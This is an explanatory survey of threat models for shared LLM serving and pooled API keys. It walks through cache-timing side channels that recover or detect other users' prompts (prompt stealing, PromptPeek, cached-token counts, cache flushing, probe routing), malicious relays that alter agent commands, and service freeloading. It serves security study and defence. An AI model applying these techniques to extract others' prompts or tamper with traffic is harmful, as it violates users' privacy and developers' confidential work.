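# Threat models for shared LLM serving and shared API keys

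## What do users of one model-serving system share?

A large language model (LLM) needs more memory and computing power than most of its users own, so most people use one over a network. A provider runs the model on its own machines and sells access through an API, an interface that other programs can call. Those machines handle requests from many tenants at once. A tenant is any party whose requests should be kept separate from everyone else's, such as a company, an account or sometimes a single person. Tenants may be rivals, and they usually don't know who the other tenants are. Sharing makes the service cheaper and faster, but it can also let one tenant's request affect delays or bills in ways that another tenant can detect.

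Security researchers describe such risks with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, what access they have, what they already know, and which kinds of attack are out of scope. Whether one user can learn another's prompts depends largely on which parts of the system they share. The simplest way to find those parts is to follow one request from start to finish.

### From the end user to the provider

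Suppose a developer has built an airline's chatbot on a provider's model. When a traveller types a question, the chatbot puts a system prompt in front of it, containing the task, some examples and safety rules. Song, Pang and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* that this text is typically static and the same for every user. Requests from different users of the chatbot therefore begin with the same text.

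Some applications also keep a semantic cache, a store of earlier answers that software searches by meaning. Fu and Feng (2023) described GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache that receives each query first and passes it to the model only if no stored answer is suitable. According to Amazon Web Services' *Overview of semantic caching*, the system turns each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the embeddings of earlier queries. In an example from Song and colleagues, "Give me suggestions for a comedy movie" would match "recommend a comedy movie". When queries from two users match, the second user may receive text that the model wrote for the first.

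If the store holds nothing suitable, the application sends the prompt to the provider with an API key, a secret string that identifies the paying account to the provider. The traveller never handles this key. The application generally uses the developer's one key for all the chatbot's users.

Users may reach a provider through a relay, a service (also called a gateway, router or aggregator) that accepts requests from its own customers and forwards them to providers. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) traces how a relay handles a request. The relay does not pass on the key that the customer uses to access it. It picks a provider for the model the customer named, translates the request into that provider's format and attaches a credential the provider will accept. This credential is often the relay's own, but under "bring your own key" (BYOK) the customer supplies it. If the attempt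 fails, the relay may retry or switch to another route, which may use a different credential. A relay can also forward the request to another relay, which makes all of these choices again. The key or account that finally reaches the provider is the upstream credential, and the provider may be unable to tell from it who wrote the prompt.

### Keys, projects and organisations

The provider checks the key before any model runs. A key is the lowest level of an account. Anthropic's *Workspaces* describes a hierarchy in which an organisation contains workspaces, a workspace can hold many keys, and every request runs in exactly one workspace. Files, batches of queued requests and some other resources belong to the workspace, so any key with sufficient permissions there can access them. Anthropic's responses carry headers that name the organisation and the workspace, so a developer can check where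 a request ran.

OpenAI's equivalent of a workspace is a project. According to OpenAI's *Managing projects in the API platform*, each project has its own keys and may have service accounts, which represent programs rather than people. Files and conversation threads stay inside the project.

Two keys can therefore belong to one security domain, a group of requests that the provider treats as coming from a single trusted party. A developer might create one key for a website and another for a phone app, so that if one leaks, it can be revoked without affecting the other. But if both keys sit in the same workspace, the provider has no reason to keep their requests apart. Sun and colleagues therefore distinguish the number of keys from the number of security domains. The domain also depends on the resource. For instance, OpenAI keeps files separate between projects, but Sun and colleagues place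 its boundary for cached prompts at the organisation level.

Allowances follow the same hierarchy. OpenAI sets rate limits, which cap requests and tokens per minute, for organisations and projects rather than individual users. On the platform of Kimi, a model family from the Chinese company Moonshot, all projects in an organisation share one balance and one set of rate limits. The traveller's question therefore uses a little of an allowance that all the chatbot's users share. OpenAI also has a separate error for when a model is temporarily overloaded. A customer can get this error while within its own limits, because other customers use the same model's capacity.

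### On the GPU

After the account check, a scheduler decides which waiting requests run next. The requests run on GPUs, which are chips built for large amounts of parallel arithmetic.

Before the model processes a prompt, software splits it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each with a number. *Automatic Prefix Caching*, a design document for the open-source serving program vLLM, gives an example in which a one-line question about an image becomes a list of ten numbers.

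The model answers a prompt in two phases, prefill and decoding. In prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. In decoding, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time. Each layer of the model computes a key and a value for every token. When the model processes later tokens, it uses the keys to determine which earlier tokens are relevant and the values to get information from them. The server stores the keys and values in the KV cache so the model doesn't have to recompute them at every step.

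*GAUSS*, a Microsoft technical report (Bharadwaj, Mallick and colleagues, 2026), describes prefill as limited by arithmetic and decoding as limited by memory traffic, since each decoding step rereads the model's weights and the KV cache to make a single token per request. Decoding one request at a time would leave most of the chip idle, so servers use batching, which advances many requests together and reads the weights once for all of them. Under continuous batching, a finished request leaves the batch after any step and a waiting one takes its place, so the other requests in a batch can change while an answer is still being generated. Some operators run prefill and decoding on separate machines and copy the KV cache from one to the other, as *Observation, Not Prediction* (2026) describes.

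Memory usually limits how many requests fit in a batch. In *I Know What You Asked*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues put the KV cache at roughly one megabyte per token. At that rate, a 10,000-token conversation takes up about 10 gigabytes. The GPU in their experiments had 80 gigabytes of memory, some of which held the model's weights.

Users feel the shared queue most directly in the time to first token (TTFT), the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the answer. Leaving network delays aside, TTFT is the wait in the queue plus the time for prefill. Bharadwaj and colleagues model the wait with a standard formula from queueing theory:

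W(k+1) = max(0, W(k) + S(k) − A(k))

Here W(k) is the wait of request number k, S(k) is the time its prefill takes, and A(k) is the gap before the next request arrives. The formula simplifies a real server to a single first-come, first-served queue, but it shows that a request's wait includes earlier requests' work, whoever sent them.

### Reusing the start of a prompt

A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* illustrates this with "river" and "bank". Once the model has processed the two together, the stored keys and values reflect the link between them, and later words can build on it. Two prompts with the same beginning, run on the same model, therefore produce the same keys and values for that beginning. In prefix caching, the server keeps the KV cache of earlier prompts and reuses it when a new prompt begins with the same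 tokens.

Wu and colleagues give a pair of prompts that match:

- "Help me translate this sentence into English"
- "Help me translate this sentence into French"

The server can reuse everything up to the last word. If the second prompt had begun "Translate this sentence", the server could have reused nothing, because the first tokens differ. It also can't reuse a passage that is only similar in meaning, or an identical passage that comes after the first difference.

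In practice, vLLM matches prompts by blocks of tokens rather than single tokens. It stores the cache in fixed-size blocks and labels each full block with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the block's tokens and everything before them. If each block holds four tokens, a new prompt that shares its first ten tokens with an old one reuses only eight, because the third block matches only in part. Providers also set minimum lengths for caching. OpenAI's minimum is 1,024 tokens on its recent models, and Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists 512 tokens for Anthropic's newest models.

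A request that finds reusable work is a cache hit; otherwise, it is a cache miss. A hit shortens prefill. In the model of Bharadwaj and colleagues, the server processes a prompt in chunks, and the number of chunks is (s − c) / Δ, rounded up, where s is the prompt's length, c the length of the cached prefix and Δ the chunk size. An 8,000-token prompt in chunks of 500 needs 16 chunks, but only two if the first 7,000 tokens are cached. The last two chunks are the slowest because they have the most preceding text to process, so prefill time falls by a smaller proportion than the number of chunks. The reduction is still noticeable. When Anthropic launched prompt caching, it reported a drop in TTFT from 11.5 to 2.4 seconds for a cached prompt of 100,000 tokens.

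A prefix-cache hit can reveal that somebody has already sent a prompt with the same opening, but the model still writes a new answer, so nobody receives another person's text. A semantic cache can return the answer to somebody's earlier prompt.

When memory fills up, vLLM discards, or evicts, the least recently used cache blocks. Among the blocks of one finished request, it evicts the last ones first, because fewer prompts are likely to match that far. On a shared machine, one tenant's traffic can evict another's entries. Anthropic promises a lifetime of five minutes by default, renewed with each use, and OpenAI promises at least 30 minutes on its recent models. A large service also has more than one cache. OpenAI keeps cached states on individual machines, so a request benefits only if it reaches a machine that holds the matching entry.

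Cache reuse can also affect the order in which requests are served. SGLang, another open-source serving program, has a scheduling rule that favors waiting requests with longer matches in the cache, so a request's place in the queue depends on what other people have recently asked.

Prefix caching exists because so much of the traffic is repeated. Bharadwaj and colleagues observe that in busy periods most requests reuse one large system prompt. Providers pass on part of the saving in their prices. Anthropic currently charges $8 per million input tokens for its model Claude Fable 5.2, and a fortieth of that, $0.20, if the tokens come from the cache. OpenAI charges a twentieth of the normal input rate for cached tokens on GPT-6.2 Astra and a tenth on most of its other recent models. The first request costs extra because the prefix has to be stored. OpenAI calculates that, at the one-tenth rate,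 ten requests with the same prefix cost 2.15 times as much as processing it once, compared with ten times as much without a cache.

A developer who sends the same system prompt all day can get those discounts from their own cache entries, without sharing a cache with other customers. Sharing between customers saves computation only when different customers send the same opening text. Customers whose prompts have nothing in common may still share the queue, the batch and the memory.

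### Two arrangements

Song and colleagues consider two ways in which an attacker and a victim can end up on the same system.

In the direct arrangement, each customer calls the provider through their own account. The victim might be a developer who spent months refining a system prompt, and the attacker might be another customer who wants to copy it. The provider can identify both customers and tell their requests apart.

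In the pooled arrangement, many end users reach the provider through one upstream credential, as the airline's travellers and the customers of many relays do. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) describes how the relay OpenRouter checks its users' credentials and then, by default, calls providers with its own. The provider therefore sees many unrelated customers as one organisation. The attacker can be anyone who signs up, and may want to know whether another user has asked about a certain subject or uploaded a certain file. A relay customer who switches to using their own provider key (BYOK), from an account that nobody else uses, returns to the direct arrangement on the provider's side.

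The difference matters because caches vary in how widely they are shared. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes caches for a single user, for an organisation and for everyone on the service. Customers in separate organisations can hit each other's entries only if the cache is global, which OpenAI and Anthropic now rule out. Pooled users may hit each other's entries even when the cache works as documented, because a single organisation's cache may serve them all. Gu and colleagues rate the risk inside an organisation as slight because its owner controls who joins. That reasoning holds for a company's staff but not for an application open to the public, whose users are not members of the organisation. Pooled users also share rate limits, a budget and, if the application keeps one for everybody, a semantic cache.

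Wu and colleagues assume an attacker who wants to reconstruct other users' prompts and has only an ordinary user's access. The attacker also knows the server's default scheduling and eviction rules and the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Song and colleagues likewise require only that the attacker can send requests and observe the responses, but they add a preparatory phase in which the attacker measures how different inputs affect timing. They study only the caches that the serving software maintains, and exclude leaks through the GPU hardware, such as its power use or internal caches.

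## Who are the attackers and the victims?

Most attackers on a shared LLM service are customers of that service, or people using a customer's application. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies, lists the parties as providers, developers, end users, intermediaries such as relays, and the outside sources whose web pages and files end up in prompts. The review found that each line of research assumes a different attacker. Work on encrypted computation assumes a curious provider, while work on jailbreaks (prompts that make a model break its rules) assumes an honest provider and a malicious user. A defence against one of these attackers may not work against the other.

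The table covers the attackers who matter when customers share a server or users share a key.

| Attacker | Victim | Aim | Minimum access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellow API customer | Developer of an application | Copy the application's system prompt | An account with the same provider, and a cache that serves both accounts |
| Fellow end user of the same application | The application's other users | Learn what they asked or uploaded | An ordinary user account |
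| Fellow customer of a relay | The relay's other customers and their users | Detect or reconstruct prompts | A relay account with some credit |
| User who takes more service than was paid for | Whoever pays for the model | Get free or extra computation | A free account, or just a public chat window |
| Outsider holding a developer's key | The developer | Run requests at the developer's expense | A copy of the key |
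| Customer who degrades or alters others' service | Other tenants on the same servers | Slow their answers or change them | Ordinary requests to slow them; usually more to change them |
| Dishonest relay operator | The relay's customers | Read or rewrite traffic, steal credentials, substitute cheaper models | Control of a relay that people use |

One person can play several roles. For example, a relay customer might look for a competitor's prompts and also run up a bill on a stolen key.

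### The two scenarios of Song and colleagues

In the direct arrangement, where customers send requests to the provider through their own accounts, an attacker can steal a developer's system prompt. Song and colleagues call this a prompt stealing attack. The attacker may want to profit from the prompt or get around its safety instructions.

In their test, on a server they ran themselves, the attacker first sent an ordinary message as a user of the victim's chatbot. This made the chatbot send its system prompt to the server, which cached it. The attacker then sent guesses directly to the server and timed the replies. This attacker doesn't have to wait for anyone else to use the chatbot, but does need direct access to the server behind it. At a commercial provider, that would normally mean a separate account, so the attack would work only if the attacker's account and the chatbot's shared a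 cache.

In the pooled arrangement, the attacker and the victim are both ordinary users of one application. Song and colleagues write that if the application relies on a public LLM API, its requests are "generally routed through the same developer's API key". They present this as normal practice, not as a measured result. The attacker may check for a single topic or file, and may also keep probing over time to piece together personal information. They use the term "peeping neighbor attack" for learning what another user's prompt was about.

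The victim in PromptPeek, the attack that Wu and colleagues developed, is another user of the same server. In its basic form the attacker doesn't choose the victim. The attacker clears the cache, waits for new prompts to arrive and reconstructs one of them, whoever sent it. Wu and colleagues also tried two variants:

- The attacker knows the template that an application's users fill in, and wants what one of them wrote in the blanks.
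- The attacker knows the user's input and wants the template that a prompt-engineering service adds to it. Here the victim is a business, as in prompt stealing.

Wu and colleagues model all users as sending requests independently to one server with one cache. They don't specify whose accounts or keys the requests use, although at a real provider that detail determines who can attack whom.

### What the victims can lose

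The attackers in the table threaten seven things:

- the fact that somebody sent a certain text
- the text itself
- personal details in the text
- commercial prompts, including system prompts and templates
- availability, meaning answers that arrive on time and unaltered
- money, including prepaid credit and free allowances
- account standing, meaning the provider's willingness to keep serving the account

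Personal details appear in ordinary requests. Song and colleagues collected examples such as a meeting agenda for a named patient's treatment, a named employee's performance review, and a travel plan with the dates and the hotel. Wu and colleagues mention bank account numbers and health records. Prompts themselves can also be worth money. Wu and colleagues took some of their test prompts from PromptBase, a marketplace for prompts.

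An attacker who already has a text can still do harm by learning that somebody else sent it to an LLM. Song and colleagues give the example of a law firm that uses an LLM to process documents. An opposing party that learns the firm has processed a certain document may discover that the firm is working on a merger or a lawsuit before this becomes public. Similarly, an investment firm that analyses companies' financial statements could reveal which companies it is considering. To show that such an attack was possible, Song and colleagues followed DeepSeek's guidelines to build a document summariser on its API, with all users sharing one account. The attacker had a list of documents and tested which of them another user had uploaded.

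Sun and colleagues point out that a cache hit shows only that some customer in the same cache domain sent the text, and it can show this only until the entry expires. It doesn't identify the law firm, so how much the opposing party learns depends on who else could have sent the document. A hit means little if the document is a public filing and the application has thousands of users, but it nearly identifies the sender if the document is an unpublished contract that only two law firms hold. A miss is weaker evidence, because the entry may have expired or the probe may have reached a different machine.

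Membership tests have commercial uses too. Somebody with a copy of a company's confidential template could check whether it is in active use. Sun and colleagues add that a hit can distinguish a real system prompt leak from a fake. This works best before the leak becomes widely known, because other people testing the same text could also cause a hit. Fahey suggests that competitors could monitor whether an organisation uses particular prompts or workflows without reconstructing them.

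An attacker probing a semantic cache can include a person's name in the query. Song and colleagues tested whether an attacker could link "Alice" to "heart disease" by asking for a meeting agenda about her treatment. A cache hit suggests that somebody asked about an Alice with heart disease, but the attacker can't tell from it which Alice, or whether the person asking was Alice, her doctor or her employer.

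### Attackers who want something other than prompts

*Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 513 open-source projects that turn free access to a chatbot or coding tool into an API for other purposes. It cites Chipotlai Max, which made the restaurant chain Chipotle's customer-support chatbot answer requests from coding programs. The operator of such a project may not have to break into anything, because each request can come from a valid free account or from a visitor who never logged in. Together, though, the requests far exceed what the provider meant to give one person.

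A key thief doesn't need the application, because the provider accepts anyone who presents the key. In a test for *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026), outsiders generated 100 million tokens with one leaked OpenAI key.

Other attackers want to delay or change the answers of users who share their server. The attacker in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) needs only ordinary requests, first filling the server's KV cache with ones that produce long answers, then adding just enough load to make the server keep interrupting work in progress. To change answers, the attacker in *HijackKV* (2026) also sends normal queries, but needs an identical copy of the model to prepare them and a server that lets users reuse one another's cached passages wherever they occur in a prompt. The prefix caches that the major providers document don't allow this kind of reuse.

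Attacking is easiest for a dishonest relay operator. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the customer's encrypted connection ends at the relay, which opens a new one to the provider, so the operator can read every prompt and answer. The danger is greatest with agents, programs that let a model run commands on the user's computer. The operator can alter a command before it reaches the agent, for example by swapping a software package for a malicious one with a similar name, and the agent can't detect the change. The operator can also attack only when a certain keyword appears, so that a short audit finds nothing.

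Liu and colleagues tested 28 paid relays from online storefronts and 400 free ones from public communities. Nine injected malicious code into answers, and 17 touched the researchers' decoy Amazon cloud credentials. These relays came from the cheap and informal end of the market, so the rates may not hold for established companies. A less noticeable fraud is to charge for one model and serve another, which *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) investigated at 17 unofficial relays.

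### Network eavesdroppers and hostile hosts

Studies of shared caches leave out two powerful attackers: somebody who watches the network, and whoever controls the machine on which the model runs.

An internet provider, a government or a stranger on café Wi-Fi can record a user's traffic without being a customer of the LLM service. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, studied what such an eavesdropper could learn without breaking the encryption. Encryption hides the words but adds only a constant to the length of each piece of data:

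size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

Many services send answers a few tokens at a time, so the pattern of packet sizes and timings varies with the topic. McDonald and Bar Or took 100 phrasings of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each one 100 times to 28 models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to recognise the topic from the packets. They projected that, with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering, an eavesdropper could find 5–20% of the money laundering conversations on 17 of the models without a false alarm. Some providers have since introduced countermeasures.

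McDonald and Bar Or inserted extra spaces into the prompts to keep caching from affecting the results, so giving every customer a separate cache would not stop this attack. An eavesdropper on the café's Wi-Fi can tell which device is talking to the service but learns only the topic, while a cache attacker may get the exact words without knowing who sent them.

Whoever controls the host machine can normally read its memory, so they don't need timing attacks. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor shields a program's memory from the host. *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a model inside such a machine, built with Intel's TDX. Each user has a dedicated virtual machine, and only legitimate users can reach the model. The attacker therefore can't send probes, and Jo and colleagues note that PromptPeek doesn't apply. Their attacker instead controls the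 host's software and has a copy of the model's weights.

A token activates only some of a model's neurons, and the attack exploits the fact that some serving programs skip the weights of the rest. The host can't read the virtual machine's protected memory, but it can block a page and detect when the virtual machine tries to use it. In Llama-2-7B, the relevant weights of one neuron take up 8 kilobytes, or two pages, so an access to either page shows that the neuron was active.

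The attacker watches 100 neurons in the model's first layer and gets a pattern of 100 yes-or-no values for each token. The attacker then runs the copy of the model, tries the most likely next tokens in order until one produces the same pattern, and moves on to the following token. Jo and colleagues tested this on models of roughly seven to eight billion parameters running on CPUs instead of GPUs. They recovered both prompts and answers almost word for word, scoring above 0.95 out of 1 on BLEU, a measure of how closely two texts match. The monitoring slowed the model by 3.7–7.2%. A server that doesn't skip weights would not leak in this way.

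PromptPeek's attacker needs to query the server, and SparSEEty's needs the target model's weights, but neither needs both. Jo and colleagues compared earlier attacks that recover tokens and found that every one required at least one of the two.

Some attackers have more access than a customer but less than a host. The attacker in *BlockJack* (2026) sends ordinary API requests but also runs software on the same physical machine as the victim. That software uses Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing nearby cells, to change which cache block the server looks up. The answer the attacker receives could then reveal something about the victim's prompt, such as a medical diagnosis. A customer with only API access can't carry out this attack.

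### The developer in the middle

The developer of the airline's chatbot can be a victim, a careless intermediary and a target of enforcement at the same time. If a visitor uses the chatbot to write software, the developer pays for the tokens. If the chatbot sends every traveller's question through one key and one traveller finds out what another asked, the developer's design made that possible. If somebody uses the chatbot to send requests that the provider forbids, those requests come from the developer's account. Unless the developer labels requests by user, the provider can do little except warn the developer or limit or close the whole account.

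Fahey describes a gap in responsibility between providers and relays, and the same gap exists for an application with a single key. To the provider, sharing a cache within one organisation looks intentional. The relay forwards requests and may not know how the provider's cache works. This carelessness can leak customers' prompts even when both follow their own rules, and neither may notice without a test.

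Providers can also take action against the sharing or resale itself. Hou and colleagues examined the terms of 62 services and found that 50 restricted redistribution and 48 restricted account sharing. If a developer resells access in violation of those terms and the provider closes the account, all of the developer's paying customers lose access.

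## What does "black-box access" allow the attacker to do?

An attacker with black-box access can send requests to a system and observe the responses, but can't see inside it. The term doesn't specify how many accounts the attacker has, what the responses contain, what the attacker learned beforehand, or whether the attacker's requests reach the same machine as the victim's. Two "black-box" attacks may therefore require very different conditions.

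Song and colleagues use "black-box" to describe the model, meaning that their attacker doesn't know its architecture or weights. In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, which presents the Fill and Squeeze attack, "black-box" "means no victim-side access", but the attacker can still practise on a similar server elsewhere. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) tests its defence against cache timing attacks by an "ordinary black-box API client", who may hold several accounts and empty the server's cache at will. Other studies describe the attacker as an ordinary user or customer, which seems to mean the same thing.

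| Study | Can send | Can observe | Knows beforehand | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues (prompt stealing) | Any prompt, directly or through the victim's chatbot; one-token outputs; requests that flush the cache | TTFT | Tokenizer, timing profile, public prompts like the victim's | One local server |
| Wu and colleagues (PromptPeek) | Batches of guesses; one-token outputs; requests that flush the cache | Order in which answers return | Tokenizer, scheduling and eviction rules; in some variants, the template or the user's input | One GPU serves everybody |
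| Gu and colleagues | Any prompt; one-token outputs | TTFT, sometimes server timings | The victim's text | No routing assumption; the victim repeats the text, 25 times in the first test |
| Fahey (CacheProbe) | Any prompt, through a relay | TTFT, cached-token count | The victim's text | Attacker picks the provider, not the server |
| Sun and colleagues (KeyPooling) | Any prompt, with small outputs | Cached-token count, price, timing, route details, errors | The opening of the victim's prompt | Outside the attacker's control |
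| *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Fill and Squeeze) | Requests with long outputs, from several identities if necessary | Gaps between streamed tokens | Default server settings; behaviour of a matching server | Everyone shares one pool of cache memory |
| Yan and Zhang (Mirage) | Any prompt, from several accounts, in timed batches; cache flushing | Timing of the whole answer | Tokenizer, templates, subject matter; has trained helper models | Attacker and victim share a cache |

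Assuming that the attacker has more access or resources makes an attack less of a threat, because fewer people can carry it out if it requires, for example, the victim's exact hardware. The same kind of assumption makes a defence more convincing, because a defence that holds against somebody who can flush the cache should also hold against somebody who can't.

### Sending requests

An API customer can normally send any text up to the model's maximum length and cap the answer at one token. Gu and colleagues use that cap because it makes the total response time equal the time to first token (TTFT). It also makes probes cheap. Most APIs offer the setting, though a relay may restrict it. Because OpenRouter refused a one-token limit for certain models, Fahey tested an older OpenAI model.

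Extra accounts help an attacker get around rate limits. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (2026) detect a cache hit by timing other requests sent just before and after the probe. On a server running at half capacity, testing for a 1,024-token text takes 51 requests within about 76 milliseconds. If a provider enforced its per-minute limit second by second, the attacker would need an allowance of about 3,000 requests a minute, or several accounts with smaller allowances. Splitting requests among accounts works only if the provider doesn't connect them. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* concedes that several identities wouldn't defeat limits on a legal entity, a payment method or the service as a whole.

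The server stores every probe the attacker sends, so a guess that missed the first time will hit the second time, whether or not the victim ever sent it. To start again, the attacker flushes the cache by sending unrelated requests until the server evicts everything older. Song and colleagues flushed a server running SGLang with only 15 requests of about 200 tokens each. This took five seconds and worked in all 10,000 of their tests. Emptying GPTCache, the semantic cache, took 1,000 unrelated requests.

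Wu and colleagues also worked out how an attacker can tell when older prompts are gone from the cache. The attacker sends filler requests that each begin with a different token, so none can reuse another's cached work, and asks for the longest possible answers. From time to time, the attacker re-sends an early filler request. If it is no longer cached, the server has probably evicted the older prompts too.

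Those 15 requests contain about 3,000 prompt tokens. A commercial cache that emptied so easily would be of little use to coding agents, whose fixed opening text alone is up to 8,794 tokens long in a collection Sun and colleagues examined. Song and colleagues didn't try to flush any real service's cache, because that could have disrupted other customers. Without flushing, their attacker has to wait for entries to expire.

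### Direct and template-built requests

The attacker in Song and colleagues' prompt stealing test needed two routes to the server. The chatbot accepted "synthesized" requests, in which a template put the system prompt in front of the user's message, and direct requests, in which the user's text reached the server unchanged. The attacker used synthesized requests to get the system prompt cached and direct requests to guess it.

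An attacker who has only the template-built route can't test guesses about the chatbot's fixed text. The server always receives the fixed text followed by whatever the attacker types. The fixed text matches every time, and the server compares the guess only with what other users typed after that text, so the response contains no information about whether the guess was right.

Probes for other users' messages still work. If a traveller asks the airline's chatbot a question U, the server caches the prefix F followed by U. An attacker who types the same question produces the same prompt and can get a cache hit on all of it. F may help the attacker, because it can make the prompt for a short question long enough to meet the provider's minimum length for caching.

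A short U can go undetected, however. Suppose F has 1,500 tokens and U has 20. On a service that counts cached tokens in steps of 128, the attacker would see 1,408 cached tokens whether or not the question matched. An uploaded document is far easier to detect because it is longer; those in Song and colleagues' test had roughly 12,000 to 24,000 tokens.

An application can also put text that differs between users, such as a name, a booking reference or earlier messages, ahead of the question. The match then ends at the first difference. *Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with a 300-token document. When the attacker knew the text before the document, a correct guess was 17.68 milliseconds faster than a wrong one. With the wrong text in front, the difference fell to 0.06 milliseconds, too little to distinguish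 from noise. The paper also attacks servers that reuse document passages anywhere in a prompt, where an unknown opening no longer gives this protection.

Agents' prompts often have no text near the start that the software fills in at run time, such as a date or folder name. In their study of relays, Sun and colleagues examined 17 public opening texts from the coding agents Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode. Fifteen contained no run-time text, and in the other two it first appeared after more than 98% of the opening text. An attacker can therefore reproduce almost everything that precedes the user's private request.

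### Three signals of a cache hit

Any client can measure time to first token (TTFT), but it includes network delay and time in the queue. Song and colleagues estimate that computing one extra prompt token on a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 0.45 milliseconds, a difference that ordinary variation can easily hide. Their attacker therefore sends a request designed to miss the cache at nearly the same time as each guess and compares the two TTFTs. Slow changes in the server's load then affect both measurements about equally.

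Some responses include the server's own timings. Gu and colleagues found these in more than half of the APIs they tested in 2024, often in undocumented HTTP headers (metadata sent with a response). Server timings exclude network delay, but they were not much better than client timings at separating cache hits from misses. Measured by average precision, on which guessing scores about 0.5, server timings scored 0.86 for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and client timings 0.79. At another provider, Lepton, the scores were 0.70 and 0.71. Network delay was therefore probably not the main source of noise.

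Many APIs also report how many input tokens came from the cache, so that developers can check their discounts. An attacker who sees this count doesn't need to time responses. Fahey reports that in 250 pairs of requests sent directly to OpenAI from one account, the count revealed caching but timing didn't. At Groq, another provider, cache hits were slower than misses on average (0.77 seconds against 0.46), although the count confirmed that the cache was working.

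The precision of the cached-token count varies even within a single relay. Of eleven Grok model listings that Sun and colleagues checked on a relay, one reported cached tokens individually and two rounded to blocks of 128. With blocks of 128, an attacker can still detect a document but usually can't tell whether a guess at the next word was right. Hiding the count may not be enough, because a discounted price can reveal the same information.

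Yan and Zhang exclude leaks through token counts from their threat model. Their defence delays cache hits so that they look as slow as misses, but if the API still reported 1,408 cached tokens, the attacker could identify the hit from that number.

Other attacks use different signals. PromptPeek relies on the order in which a batch of answers comes back. Fill and Squeeze measures the time between tokens to estimate how full the server's memory is. It loses that signal if the provider releases the output in larger pieces.

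### Prior knowledge

An attacker who guesses a prompt one token at a time has to split text into tokens the same way the server does. Wu and colleagues consider the tokenizer always available, because OpenAI publishes its tokenizers so that customers can calculate their bills, and open models come with theirs. An attacker testing for a complete document doesn't need the tokenizer. Gu and colleagues avoided the issue by building prompts from single letters separated by spaces, which common tokenizers turn into one token per letter.

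PromptPeek also depends on SGLang's rule of favoring requests with longer cache matches, which Wu and colleagues describe as the default. Sun and Xiao later read the code and documentation of the main serving programs, including a recent version of SGLang, and found that all of them serve waiting requests in order of arrival by default. An attacker can no longer assume that a server favors longer matches, and commercial providers may use their own schedulers.

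An attacker could realistically carry out the preparatory phase of Song and colleagues' attack as a customer. They can send a new text, send it again and compare the delays, and repeat this until the difference between cache hits and misses is clear. They know which requests should hit because they sent them all.

The attacker in Fill and Squeeze trains a small model to estimate the server's memory use from the gaps between tokens. The training examples must include the true memory use, which no API reports, so the attacker has to build a matching server and collect the examples there. Building that server requires a good idea of the target's model, hardware and settings, even though the paper's threat model assumes the attacker knows nothing about the target's internals.

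Hardware can affect even an attack that needs no training. Sun and Xiao tuned a set of requests to detect 1,024-token texts on one type of GPU, the L40S. The same requests produced no usable signal on an H100, whose default settings let the server process four times as many tokens per step. An attacker can estimate this limit by sending a burst of requests to an idle server and noting which answers arrive together, but a busy commercial service may rarely be idle.

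Many attacks use a helper model to suggest likely next words. Song and colleagues trained theirs on a public collection of more than 350,000 synthetic system prompts, after setting aside 200 as the victims' prompts. The helper learned from prompts of the same kind as its targets. It would be harder to get similar training prompts for a company's unusual, carefully guarded prompt. Wu and colleagues used the same model as the helper and the target, which is possible with an open model but not with one that only its provider can run.

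Gu and colleagues, Fahey, and KeyPooling controlled both the attacker's and the victim's accounts. This is a sound and ethical way to test whether two accounts share a cache, but it means the attacker knew when to probe and, in the basic tests, what text to look for. A real attacker has to work out both before the cache entry expires.

### Reaching the victim's server

Where servers keep separate caches, a probe can detect a text only if it reaches one that holds it. Suppose there are N servers, only one of them holds the victim's text, and each request goes to a random server. One probe reaches the right server with probability 1/N and misses it with probability 1 − 1/N. The chance that at least one of i independent probes reaches it is

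1 − (1 − 1/N)^i

With four servers, one probe has a 25% chance of reaching the right one. All five probes miss with probability 0.75^5, or about 24%, so five probes have about a 76% chance of reaching it. With 100 servers, an attacker would need about 143 probes for the same chance.

Even after reaching the right server, an attacker can't tell from a hit alone that the victim sent the text, because each probe that misses leaves its own copy behind. If five identical probes go to four servers, at least two must land on the same one, so the attacker will probably see a hit even if the victim never sent the text. One remedy is to send a fresh random text equally often and check whether the suspected text produces more hits, or earlier ones.

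Sun and Xiao measured the effect of routing with two and four servers. They report the one-shot advantage, which is the chance that a test answers "cached" when a text is cached minus the chance that it does when the text isn't. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect test scores 1. Under cache affinity, the router sends a request to the server that already holds the longest matching prefix. Under round robin, it sends requests to the servers in turn. The table gives their results for a 1,024-token text.

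| Servers | Routing | Probes | Advantage at a quarter of capacity | Advantage at half of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Cache affinity | One | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Two | Round robin | One | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Two | Round robin | One per server | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Four | Cache affinity | One | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Four | Round robin | One | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Four | Round robin | One per server | 0.41 | 0.34 |

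On two servers, round robin roughly halved the attacker's advantage, as the formula predicts. On four, a single probe reached the victim's text in only 13% of trials, not the predicted 25%. This may be because round robin isn't random. Where a probe lands depends on how many requests arrived after the victim's.

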